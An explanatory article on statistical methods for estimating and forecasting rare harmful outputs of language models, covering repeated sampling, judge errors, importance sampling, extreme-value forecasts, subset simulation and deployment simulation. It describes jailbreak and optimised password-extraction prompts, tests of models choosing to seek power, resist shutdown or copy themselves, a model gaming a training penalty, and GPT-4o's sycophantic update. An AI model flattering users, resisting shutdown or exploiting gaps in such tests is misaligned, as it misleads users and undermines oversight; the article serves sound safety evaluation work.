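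The table makes the effect of repetition look somewhat larger than it is, because the two columns differ in how the answers were generated as well as in how many there were. If 30% of the random answers to a request are harmful, the greedy answer may still be harmless, while five or ten random answers would probably include a harmful one. One random answer per request would have been a fairer baseline.

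Even 10,000 answers to a single request leave a lot of uncertainty about how often it produces a harmful one. If exactly one answer is harmful, the 95% range for the true probability runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. If none is harmful, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 3,300.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt in a large test set is impractical, so Broadwater and Broadwater looked for a way to choose which prompts to sample more. They trained a program on the results of their test with five answers per prompt, then used it to rank the prompts that had passed all five times by how likely they seemed to fail. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the top tenth of this ranking contained 25.4% of the hidden failures, meaning the prompts that failed when 150 answers were sampled. For a Gemma model the figure was 18.7%, and a random tenth would contain about 10%. Simply choosing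 the prompts most similar to known failures worked almost as well for Qwen. The method saves effort but can't certify a prompt as safe, because about three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth.

### Whether every model fails eventually

A sceptic could object that the percentages in Angell and colleagues' experiment were bound to rise with more samples. If a model draws from all possible tokens, every text has some probability, so with enough samples every model would give a harmful answer to every request. Llama-3.2-1B nearly reached that point. The 74% figure for Llama-3.1-8B therefore means little unless one also states that it took 10,000 answers per request.

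Despite this objection, some small probabilities matter more than others. A service that handles a billion messages a day will almost certainly not produce a harmful answer in a century if that answer has a probability of one in 10³⁰, but it could produce the answer every day if the probability is one in 10,000. The number of samples was also the same for all five models, and Olmo-3-7B still gave no harmful answer to 82.1% of the requests.

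As with WeirdChat's patterns, the number of harmful answers users get depends on how common the request is. But a determined user could repeat even a rare request thousands of times. The company might notice this, and the user would still have to pick out the harmful answer.

### Judge errors at low rates

A judge model also makes more mistakes as the number of answers grows. Suppose a judge has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it flags one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful. In a test with one answer to each of 313 requests, the chance of at least one false positive would be only about a quarter. With 10,000 answers to each request, the judge would make about ten such mistakes per request. The chance of at least one would be 99.995%, so a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on virtually every request.

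The rate of flagged answers depends on the true rate and on both kinds of error, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

flagged rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Here r is the true rate of harmful answers, s is the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful answers it catches) and f is its false-positive rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the flagged rate is an unbiased estimate of the true rate only if the judge is perfect. If r is 0.01%, s is 90% and f is 0.1%, the flagged rate is about 0.109%, or 11 times the true rate.

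Anyone who knows s and f can solve the equation for r, which gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

r = (flagged rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

With the figures above, this correction recovers the true rate of 0.01%. But if the tester believes the false-positive rate is 0.1% when it is really 0.11%, the correction gives about 0.02%, twice the true rate. People would have to label hundreds of thousands of harmless answers to tell 0.10% from 0.11% reliably. The correction is therefore useful for common failures but nearly useless for failures that are rarer than the judge's mistakes.

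The judge in Angell and colleagues' experiment must have been much better than this, at least on Olmo-3-7B, since it flagged nothing in 10,000 answers to most of the requests. Even if every flag for Olmo were false, a uniform false-positive rate of about one in 50,000 would explain the 17.9%. The same rate would explain only about 18% for Llama-3.1-8B, far short of 74%. But a judge may well make more mistakes on one model than another, for instance if the first gives evasive answers and the second refuses plainly.

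In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, and many turned out to be harmless. Other judge models also did badly on these answers, and one was right only 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests. That figure overstates how often judges are wrong in ordinary testing, because the researchers left out every answer that StrongREJECT had judged harmless, including the obvious refusals. Still, some of Llama's 74% may well be false alarms. False alarms probably don't explain the whole effect of repeated sampling, though, since *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) corrected for them and still found many more failures with repeated sampling than with a single answer.

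*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers to each request before counting the request as a failure. For rare failures, people could also read the flagged answers themselves. A test of 313 requests with 10,000 answers each produces 3.13 million answers, and a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 3,100 of them, which a small team could read in a few days.

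Reading flagged answers doesn't reveal the failures the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught only about a fifth of the types of fault in customer transactions handled by AI agents. In one set of conversations it flagged nothing, and no correction can recover a true rate from zero flags. Missed failures also raise the limit given by the rule of three. If a judge catches only 20% of harmful answers, the limit after n clean tests is 3/(0.2 × n), or 15/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit would be 5,000 failures per million uses instead of 1,000.

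### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers that testers need to estimate a small probability. They draw the answers from a proposal model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then reduce the weight of each harmful answer according to how much less likely the original model is to give it. WeirdChat's search used a proposal model to calculate a lower bound on the probability of a behaviour. Importance sampling estimates the probability itself:

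estimate = (1/k) × sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the k sampled answers

For each answer x, h(x) is 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 if not. The original model gives that exact answer with probability p(x), and the proposal model gives it with probability q(x). In an invented example, only two harmful answers are possible.

| Answer | Original model | Proposal model | Weight p(x)/q(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
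| A, harmful | 8 in 100,000 | 20% | 0.0004 |
| B, harmful | 2 in 100,000 | 20% | 0.0001 |
| All others, harmless | 99,990 in 100,000 | 60% | Multiplied by zero |

The original model gives one harmful answer in 10,000 on average, so a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of containing none. A typical sample of 100 answers from the proposal model contains A 20 times and B 20 times. The estimated rate of harmful answers for the original model is then (20 × 0.0004 + 20 × 0.0001)/100 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. A sample with 25 As and 15 Bs would give 0.000115, which is still close.

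The method can go badly wrong if the proposal model misbehaves in a different way from the original. Suppose the original model gives a third harmful answer, C, nine times in 10,000, and the proposal model gives it only once in 10,000. The true rate of harmful answers is now one in 1,000. But 100 answers from the proposal model will almost certainly not include C, so the estimate will stay near one in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. If C does appear, its weight of 9 will push the estimate to about 9%, which is 90 times too high. The method is still correct on average, because the rare huge overestimates balance the usual underestimates. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) shows that, in general, an estimate from too few samples is very likely to be well below the true probability.

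Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found that about e to the power D samples are enough, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a rare failure, D compares the original model's harmful answers with the proposal model's answers. In the example with two harmful answers, D is about 1.1, so about 3 samples are enough. Adding C raises D to about 8.1 and the required number to more than 3,000. Testers can't calculate D exactly without already knowing which harmful answers the original model gives, so a sample can be too small without anyone noticing.

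The method has worked well on small models. Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have only a 5% chance of including any harmful ones. They also estimated how often two models flattered users or invented facts in reply to harmless but leading questions. The method reduced the number of samples needed more for flattery, the rarer fault. These comparisons leave out the work of preparing the proposal model.

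The smallest estimates are much less certain. The comparison with ordinary sampling excluded requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000, because there was nothing to compare. For one request to Phi-4, the method estimated the probability of a harmful answer at five in a trillion. At that rate, ordinary sampling would take about 200 billion answers to produce one harmful answer on average.

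In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) report a rival method that outperformed importance sampling on Qwen 3 4B. They took requests with no harmful answer in 100 tries and predicted which ones would get at least one in 100,000 tries. Their method did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers. So far it has succeeded on only one small model. It requires a second model in which the failure is common, and it depends on a regularity that they observed but can't guarantee elsewhere.

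Access is the main practical obstacle to importance sampling. Angell and colleagues' version requires the original model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models unless the developer cooperates. The judge's errors also affect the estimate, and a false positive can do more damage in a small sample. In the example with A and B, a harmless answer has an average weight of about 1.7. If the judge wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 100, the estimate would rise from 0.01% to about 1.7%. Testers should read any flagged answer with an unusually large weight before trusting the estimate.

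Angell and colleagues tested only single messages to models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. For longer conversations, they propose multiplying the ratios p(x)/q(x) from every turn, which would compound small differences between the original model and the proposal model. If the original model were twice as likely as the proposal model to give each of ten replies, the conversation's weight would be 1,024. Testers would therefore probably need far more samples to estimate how often an agent fails in a long session. Predicting the worst result on untested requests takes a further step.

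## Forecasting failures on inputs not yet tested

Sampling thousands of answers shows how a model responds to the prompts in a test set. But users will send millions of others, and the worst of those may be far worse than any the testers tried. Hydrologists have a similar problem when they estimate the highest flood in 1,000 years from a few decades of measurements. They use extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. In 2025 Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, applied the same theory to language models.

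The forecasting method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, so that only the number of prompts changes. It estimates each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single try gets a harmful answer, instead of recording one pass or fail. A prompt that gets a harmful answer once in 100 tries will probably pass a single try, as will one that gets a harmful answer once in a billion tries, but their elicitation probabilities distinguish them. If several test prompts have probabilities near one in 100, a larger set would probably contain prompts with higher probabilities.

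The method forecasts three quantities:

- The worst-prompt risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if each of n prompts gets one answer.

The aggregate risk can be high even if every prompt looks fairly safe, because small probabilities add up over many prompts.

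### From ten scores to a forecast

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. For example, 0.001 gives −1.93, 0.01 gives −1.53 and 0.5 gives 0.37. Any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so extending a line through the scores can't produce a probability outside that range.

Next, they take the ten highest scores in the test set. In a set of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 1,000 scores at least as high as the top prompt, two in 1,000 score at least as high as the runner-up, and so on. They plot the logarithm of this share, S, against the score and fit a straight line:

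ln S = a × score + b

The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach the higher scores. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they need the score Q that only one prompt in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, and ln(1/n) is the same as −ln n, so:

−ln n = a × Q + b

Q = −(ln n + b) / a

The paper gives the formula as −(ln n − b)/a, which doesn't follow from the step before it. This is evidently a misprint, since the formula gives absurd results even for prompts in the test set. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses the method and gives the correct formula.

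The formula for Q implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln p by the same factor. The example below is invented and uses two measured points instead of ten.

| Rank of prompt | Elicitation probability | −ln p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 0.001 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 (measured) | 4.61 | −1.53 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.046 (forecast) | 3.07 | −1.12 |
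| Top 1 in 100,000 | 0.13 (forecast) | 2.05 | −0.72 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.26 (forecast) | 1.36 | −0.31 |

Between the two measured prompts, −ln p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 3.07 for one prompt in 10,000, which is a probability of 0.046. After one more division, the worst of 100,000 prompts would get a harmful answer about once in eight tries, compared with once in 100 for the worst prompt in the test set. In this example a is about −5.7 and b about −15.6, so the misprinted formula would give the top 1 in 100 prompt a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.001.

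Small measurement errors affect the forecast more the further the line is extended. If the second prompt's probability were 0.005 instead of 0.01, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would fall from 0.13 to 0.044. Fitting the line to ten points makes it less sensitive to an error in any one of them, but ten is still few, and another test set of the same size would have a different top ten.

The main reason to expect a straight line is a theorem about maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share above a high score falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues expect this type by analogy with training. A model's error falls regularly as its developers train it for longer, and picking the worst of more and more prompts is a little like training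 for longer. The analogy is rather loose, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 requests for dangerous information. For each request, a version of Claude that does not refuse such tasks wrote 100,000 different prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew a test set of 100 to 1,000 prompts and a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000, and used the first to forecast how bad the worst prompt in the second would be. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. To save money, they calculated the probability that the model would write one specific harmful sentence, which requires no sampling.

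They compared the line, which depends only on the ten worst prompts, with a log-normal baseline. The baseline fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts, so it depends mostly on ordinary ones.

| Forecast | Average error, line | Average error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | Factor of 47 | Factor of 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
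| Aggregate risk | Factor of 19 | Factor of 330 |

The worst-prompt forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while the baseline forecasts were too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The forecasts were off by a factor of 47 on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. Because the average absolute error was below 0.02, both the forecast and the actual probability must have been very small in most of these misses. Raising the number of test prompts from 100 to 1,000 cut the average error from a factor of about 105 to about 22, while the baseline barely improved.

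The probability of one particular sentence is a poor measure of danger, since a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key term. The cases that matter most to a developer are those in which no test prompt produced harmful answers more than half the time but some prompt in the larger set did. The forecast correctly exceeded 50% in 75% of these cases but missed the other quarter, whereas assuming that the larger set would be no worse than the test set would have missed all of them.

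The method also worked on prompts not designed as attacks. The researchers generated about 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions about whether it would seek power, resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by a factor of about 1.15 on average, compared with 1.3 for the baseline. When the researchers averaged the model's choices over ten questions, the line's forecasts were not clearly better than the baseline's. A model's choice between two options may also be weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

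Forecasts can also help red teamers choose their tools. Jones and colleagues considered a team that could use either a cheap model to write many attack prompts or an expensive one to write fewer. In 63% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted which option would find the worse prompt. Always choosing the option that won more often would have been right in 54% of cases. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

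In all of these experiments, the larger set had at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extending the line by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked the method that far. Attackers also change their prompts once they see what a model refuses, which breaks the assumption that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest partly addressing this by continuing to forecast after release. A company could regularly refit the line to its users' latest prompts, and would then need to forecast only a short way ahead.

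### A failure mode that the test set misses

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the method inherently tends to forecast too high, which is consistent with only 34% of worst-prompt forecasts being too low. Even if the true scores followed a straight line exactly, chance would scatter the ten highest test scores around it, and on average the fitted line would rise too quickly. In the example above, if the worst of 100,000 prompts had a probability of 0.13, the forecast from 1,000 test prompts would typically be about 0.21. This error is on the safe side, and it grows with the length of the extrapolation.

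The forecast can be far too low, however, if the test set contains no examples of a rare type of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 contains a glitch token that makes the model give a harmful answer 90% of the time. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing no such prompt. Its ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary prompts, and the line would still give 0.13 for the worst prompt in a later set of 100,000. But that set would have a 99% chance of containing at least one glitch-token prompt, which would make the true figure 0.9.

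This is the most serious objection to the method. The ten ordinary scores might lie on a perfectly straight line, so the developer would see no sign of a problem in the data. Repeating the forecast with more answers per prompt wouldn't help either, because it wouldn't add the missing prompts.

The forecast depends on how common the rare type of prompt is. If one prompt in 1,000 contained the glitch token, the test set would include one on average, and the forecast would change drastically depending on whether it included none, one or two. If one prompt in 20 contained it, the test set would include about 50. All ten of the highest scores would then probably come from those prompts, so the line would describe the right ones. The worst case is therefore a type of prompt that is too rare for the test but common enough to turn up in use.

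Forecasts can also be too high. The line always approaches a probability of 1 as the number of prompts grows, but some failures may level off below that. Schwarzer and Niekum measured four properties of a small Qwen model on prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For three of them, including the toxicity of the text and the chance of starting with a rude word, the scores levelled off near the top and the line went too high. The fourth, a measure of how predictable the text was, followed the theory fairly closely. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that works for one behaviour will work for another.

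### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the line fits it better. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a pool of prompts at random into a small set and a large one. They fit the line to the small set and penalise the model according to the squared difference between the forecast and the highest scores in the large set.

A model can reduce this penalty by failing more often on the small set until the forecast matches the failures in the large one. This often happened with the simplest version of the method. The researchers therefore blocked the parts of each training step that would have made a prompt riskier, and added a second penalty to preserve the model's ordinary performance.

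The first experiment was a game in which Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, was given a one-word password and told never to reveal it. Most prompts tried to get the password with ordinary tricks, but about 0.3% ended in a string of tokens that a program had optimised to extract it. The small set had 44 prompts and the large one 891, so the small set usually contained no optimised prompts, while the large set almost always contained at least one.

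On passwords the model had not seen in training, the typical error in the worst-prompt forecast fell from a factor of about 57 to less than 2. Ordinary fine-tuning, which only trained the model not to reveal passwords, made them about as safe, but it improved the forecasts much less and changed the model's answers to unrelated prompts over 100 times as much.

In the second experiment, a program had to cross an 8 × 8 grid without stepping on traps. About 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps and the rest had none. The risk score was the difference between the program's result and the best possible one. Training for predictability cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning (15). When the researchers also corrected each forecast using the errors from earlier ones, training for predictability cut the error by a factor of 52 and ordinary fine-tuning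 by a factor of 26. The worst risk score also fell to less than a third of its original value.

These experiments are very small, and the benefit may not last as models grow. When Schwarzer and Niekum repeated the password game with Qwen3-8B in three runs, the squared error fell by a factor of only about 1.4. The improvement was small partly because forecasts for the larger model were better to begin with, which is encouraging for the original method.

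A more basic limitation is that developers can't put examples of a failure mode in the training pool if they don't know about it. The pool included optimised prompts, so the final test contained new passwords but no new type of attack. The remedy therefore helps with a rare failure mode that a small test set happens to miss, but much less with one nobody has thought of.

A simpler approach for known failure modes is to test each one separately. Suppose a catalogue contains several wrong-language answers to prompts with markup tags. A developer could write 1,000 prompts with tags, fit a line to those alone, and combine the forecast with an estimate of how often users send such prompts. This is a good use for catalogues, even though they can't supply failure rates.

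### Subset simulation

Extrapolation estimates how bad unseen prompts could be without producing any, whereas subset simulation produces them in stages and tracks how rare they are. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published subset simulation in 2001 to help engineers estimate how often a structure will fail under rare loads. In September 2026, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* introduced RareTrap, which applies the method to language models.

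The method splits one small probability into several larger ones. If one prompt in ten gets an answer of over 600 tokens, and one in ten of those gets an answer of over 1,300, then one prompt in 100 gets an answer of over 1,300. To estimate how often a model writes 20,000 tokens or more, RareTrap works as follows:

1. It generates 1,000 random prompts and records the length of each answer.
2. It keeps the 100 prompts with the longest answers and uses the shortest of those 100 answers as a threshold.
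3. It makes small random changes to these 100 prompts to produce 900 more, and rejects any change that takes the answer below the threshold.
4. It repeats the second and third steps with the new set of 1,000 until at least 100 of the answers reach 20,000 tokens.

Each round of selection keeps a tenth of the prompts, which gives:

estimated probability = 0.1^(rounds of selection) × share of the final set that reaches the target

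For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2, the first threshold was 637 tokens and the next was 1,267. In the final set, 93% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.93%. With these prompts, an answer that passed about 1,300 tokens usually kept going until the software stopped it.

RareTrap needed 2,800 answers for this estimate. At a rate of 0.93%, ordinary sampling would have found about 26 failures in the same number of answers, so the method saved little effort. It is more useful for rarer failures. For example, RareTrap estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a high reasoning allowance, would reach 20,000 tokens on one prompt in 3,000. That took 3,700 answers, in which ordinary sampling would have found about one failure. For a failure with a probability of one in a million, RareTrap would in principle need about 5,500 answers, while ordinary sampling would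 need three million to find three examples.

Nobody has checked RareTrap's accuracy at that level. The researchers compared it with ordinary sampling in four cases. In each case, the average of five RareTrap estimates fell within the 95% range from ordinary sampling. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these cases cover.

Subset simulation also needs a failure that comes in degrees, so that prompts can be ranked by how close they are to it. Length works well because 5,000 tokens is partway to 20,000. An answer in Russian is harder, because most English answers aren't partly Russian. Someone with access to the model's internals could measure the probability of a Russian first word, but RareTrap uses only the answers. Subset simulation also searches by making small changes to prompts that already do badly, so it can miss a separate group of dangerous prompts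 if no intermediate prompts lead to it. It would easily miss a glitch token that works perfectly or not at all, as extrapolation would.

### Why RareTrap's probabilities are not deployment rates

RareTrap's probabilities refer to prompts that no ordinary user would send, so they don't imply that one in 3,000 of Claude's users gets an answer of 20,000 tokens. RareTrap represents each prompt as 200 random numbers so that it can make small changes to it, then converts the numbers into 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a second model, the surrogate. The resulting prompts are strings of unrelated fragments, and the safety filter used by Claude's provider blocked 73% of them.

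The probability of a failure depends on the surrogate, because changing the surrogate changes the population of prompts. Qwen3.8-27B repeated itself endlessly on about 5% of prompts with one surrogate and 0.09% with another, and neither figure is wrong. Phi-4-reasoning reached 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts tested, but it probably doesn't do so on ordinary questions, since it would then be barely usable.

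The researchers recommend using the figures to compare models on the same prompts. Among the ten models with public weights, the share of prompts that led to 20,000 tokens with one common surrogate ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. A difference that large is probably meaningful, but smaller ones may not be, because the comparison also depends on the surrogate. With one surrogate, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning was 1.2 times as likely as Qwen3.8-27B to repeat itself, and with another it was seven times as likely. Estimating a rate for real use requires prompts like those that real users send, which is where OpenAI's deployment simulation starts.

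### Earlier work on rare outputs

For language models, research on this kind of problem goes back at least to a 2024 paper by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes that paper's set-up and tries to improve on its methods. In this set-up, the input varies at random and the model always picks its most probable next token. The task is to estimate how often the model outputs one particular token, when the probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

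Wu and Hilton could check their estimates because the models were tiny. They ran the models on more than four billion random inputs of each type and counted how often each token appeared. The counts for the rarest tokens are still somewhat uncertain, since a token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times.

Some of the methods search for inputs that produce the token, then correct for the search with importance sampling. For the rarest tokens, they often found no such input and gave an estimate of zero. Another method avoids zeros by splitting the model's internal activity for each input into two parts and combining every first part with every second part, so 1,000 inputs provide a million artificial examples. This treats the two parts as independent, which they are not, and the estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

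Parulekar and Liu work in stages, as subset simulation does, but make small changes to the model's internal activity instead of the text. Their estimates were closer to the truth on average than the older method's, but varied more from token to token. The new method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The older one did better when underestimates counted much more, because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model might therefore sensibly prefer the older method, even though it is less accurate on average.

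The new method has to assume a shape for the distribution of internal activity, and some of its estimates were far too low because the assumed shape was wrong. Another 2026 successor, by Wu and others, calculates how the distribution changes from layer to layer without running any inputs. Parulekar and Liu report that Wu's method can beat ordinary sampling, but so far only on simple networks with random weights.

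This work is still far from forecasting the failures in WeirdChat or the incident databases. Encouragement of self-harm can take many forms, so it is harder to recognise than a single token. RareTrap evaluates whole answers and needs no access to the model's internals, but it has so far measured only length and repetition.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

These methods all require someone to define the failure first. They can't estimate how many failures belong to kinds that nobody has seen. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked on a similar problem while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published the solution in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is:

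chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ failures sampled

Suppose a developer collects 500 failures at random, sorts them into kinds, and finds that 40 are the only one of their kind. The next failure then has about a 40/500, or 8%, chance of being a new kind.

This works because the next failure is in almost the same position as one picked at random from the 500 and compared with the other 499. The only difference is that the next failure is compared with 500 others. Of the 500 failures, 40 are the only one of their kind, so the chance of picking one that would be new to the rest is 8%.

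The estimate doesn't show how many kinds of failure remain unseen or how severe they are. The 8% could consist of 80 kinds that each account for 0.1% of failures, or 8,000 kinds that each account for 0.001%. The estimate is more useful when combined with a failure rate. If one use in 10,000 fails, a failure of a new kind would occur about once in 125,000 uses. In a service with a million uses a day, that would be about eight such failures a day at first.

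The formula assumes that failures are independent random draws from one unchanging population. Incident databases violate this assumption in several ways, which bias the formula's estimates in different directions.

Merging similar reports makes the estimate too high. If the developer's 500 failures belong to 100 kinds and an editor keeps one example of each, the catalogue has 100 entries, each the only one of its kind, and the formula gives 100%. Editors of the AI Incident Database and the Agent Incident Registry merge less than this, but they do combine reports of the same event, and journalists rarely cover repeats of a familiar failure.

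Publicity can make the estimate too low, because a famous case prompts reports of similar failures, which increases the share of familiar kinds in the catalogue. An automated search has the same effect when it looks for more prompts like those that have already worked.

The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the failures. The Russian answer about the lifeboat is one of many if every wrong-language answer counts as one kind, but it may be the only one if "answers in Russian about ethics" is a separate kind. Finally, the population changes whenever a developer releases a new model.

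A company could meet the assumptions much better with its own records. It would draw conversations at random from one model over a short period, find the failures in them, and have people sort the failures under fixed rules before counting. If there were one failure in 10,000 conversations, finding 500 failures would mean checking five million conversations. The company would also have to recognise failures that don't fit any existing rubric, or the estimate would leave out the kinds it is supposed to measure.

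Applying the formula to prompts instead of failures would take less work and would help with the weakness that Schwarzer and Niekum identified. Suppose a developer sorts 1,000 randomly chosen user prompts by type, and 30 of them are the only one of their type. About 3% of later prompts, or 3,000 in every 100,000, would be of types missing from the test set. The developer still wouldn't know whether any of the 3,000 were dangerous, but would know roughly how many prompts the forecast didn't cover.

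## Comparing pre-release tests with what happened in use

The papers on these forecasting methods compare the forecasts with results from larger sets of test prompts, not with real use. Comparing them with real use is harder because usually only the developer has both the test results and the users' conversations. OpenAI published a comparison of test results with real use in June 2026, covering four of its models. Interpreting it first requires knowing what developers normally test and report.

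### What system cards report

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing its safety tests and their results. The main content-safety test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations from real traffic that OpenAI chose because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The text that introduces the test doesn't say how many prompts are in each category or how many answers the model gave to each prompt. Without those two numbers, readers can't use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from a test with no failures.

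The same card gives more information about uncertainty and worst cases for other tests. Several use jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Result that OpenAI reports | Uncertainty or worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversations from real traffic | Share of safe answers | A note that scores vary somewhat |
| Fixed set of jailbreak prompts | Share of attacks refused | 95% confidence intervals |
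| Jailbreaks over several turns | Share of cases in which the model resists all n attempts | Worst case for each n |
| Malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads | 99.79% resisted, up from 96.23% | Average over all attacks |
| Simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | About half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparison with one earlier model |

The test with n attempts comes closest to measuring rare failures, because an average over single attempts would not show how the risk grows as attempts are repeated.

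Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarises most results as comparisons with Claude Opus 5, and describes a small drop on election questions as within the margin of error. In single-message tests, the new model gave slightly fewer harmless responses, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Either format alone would have missed some of these changes. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper that similarly criticises single-prompt tests and refusal rates.

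### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 after tests had looked good, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI wrote that May that the model had become too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's automated tests before release had found no problems, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so it had no figure to weigh against the good results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

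The flattery was common enough for users to notice it within days. Collecting more answers to the same test prompts would not have revealed the problem, because nobody was scoring them for flattery. The trial may even have counted it as a strength, since people often enjoy being flattered. The testers' unease, much like a doctor's case report, was correct but had no numbers behind it. OpenAI later promised to block releases over such problems even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

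### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's comparison uses a method called deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It replaces hand-picked test prompts with a random sample of what people recently asked:

1. The researchers sample conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
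2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit looks through these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A judge model counts the known kinds, and the share of answers that show each kind becomes the forecast.
5. After the release, the same judge model counts the same kinds in real conversations.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm, and the other nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned. The sample leaves out business customers, users who haven't let OpenAI use their data, and conversations with attached files.

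The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts in March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They evaluate the April forecasts.

### Which way the rates moved

A developer first wants to know whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's difficult prompts, which cover nine of the content categories. Each category was compared across three releases, giving 27 cases. In 13 of them, the observed rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these, and the difficult prompts in seven. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

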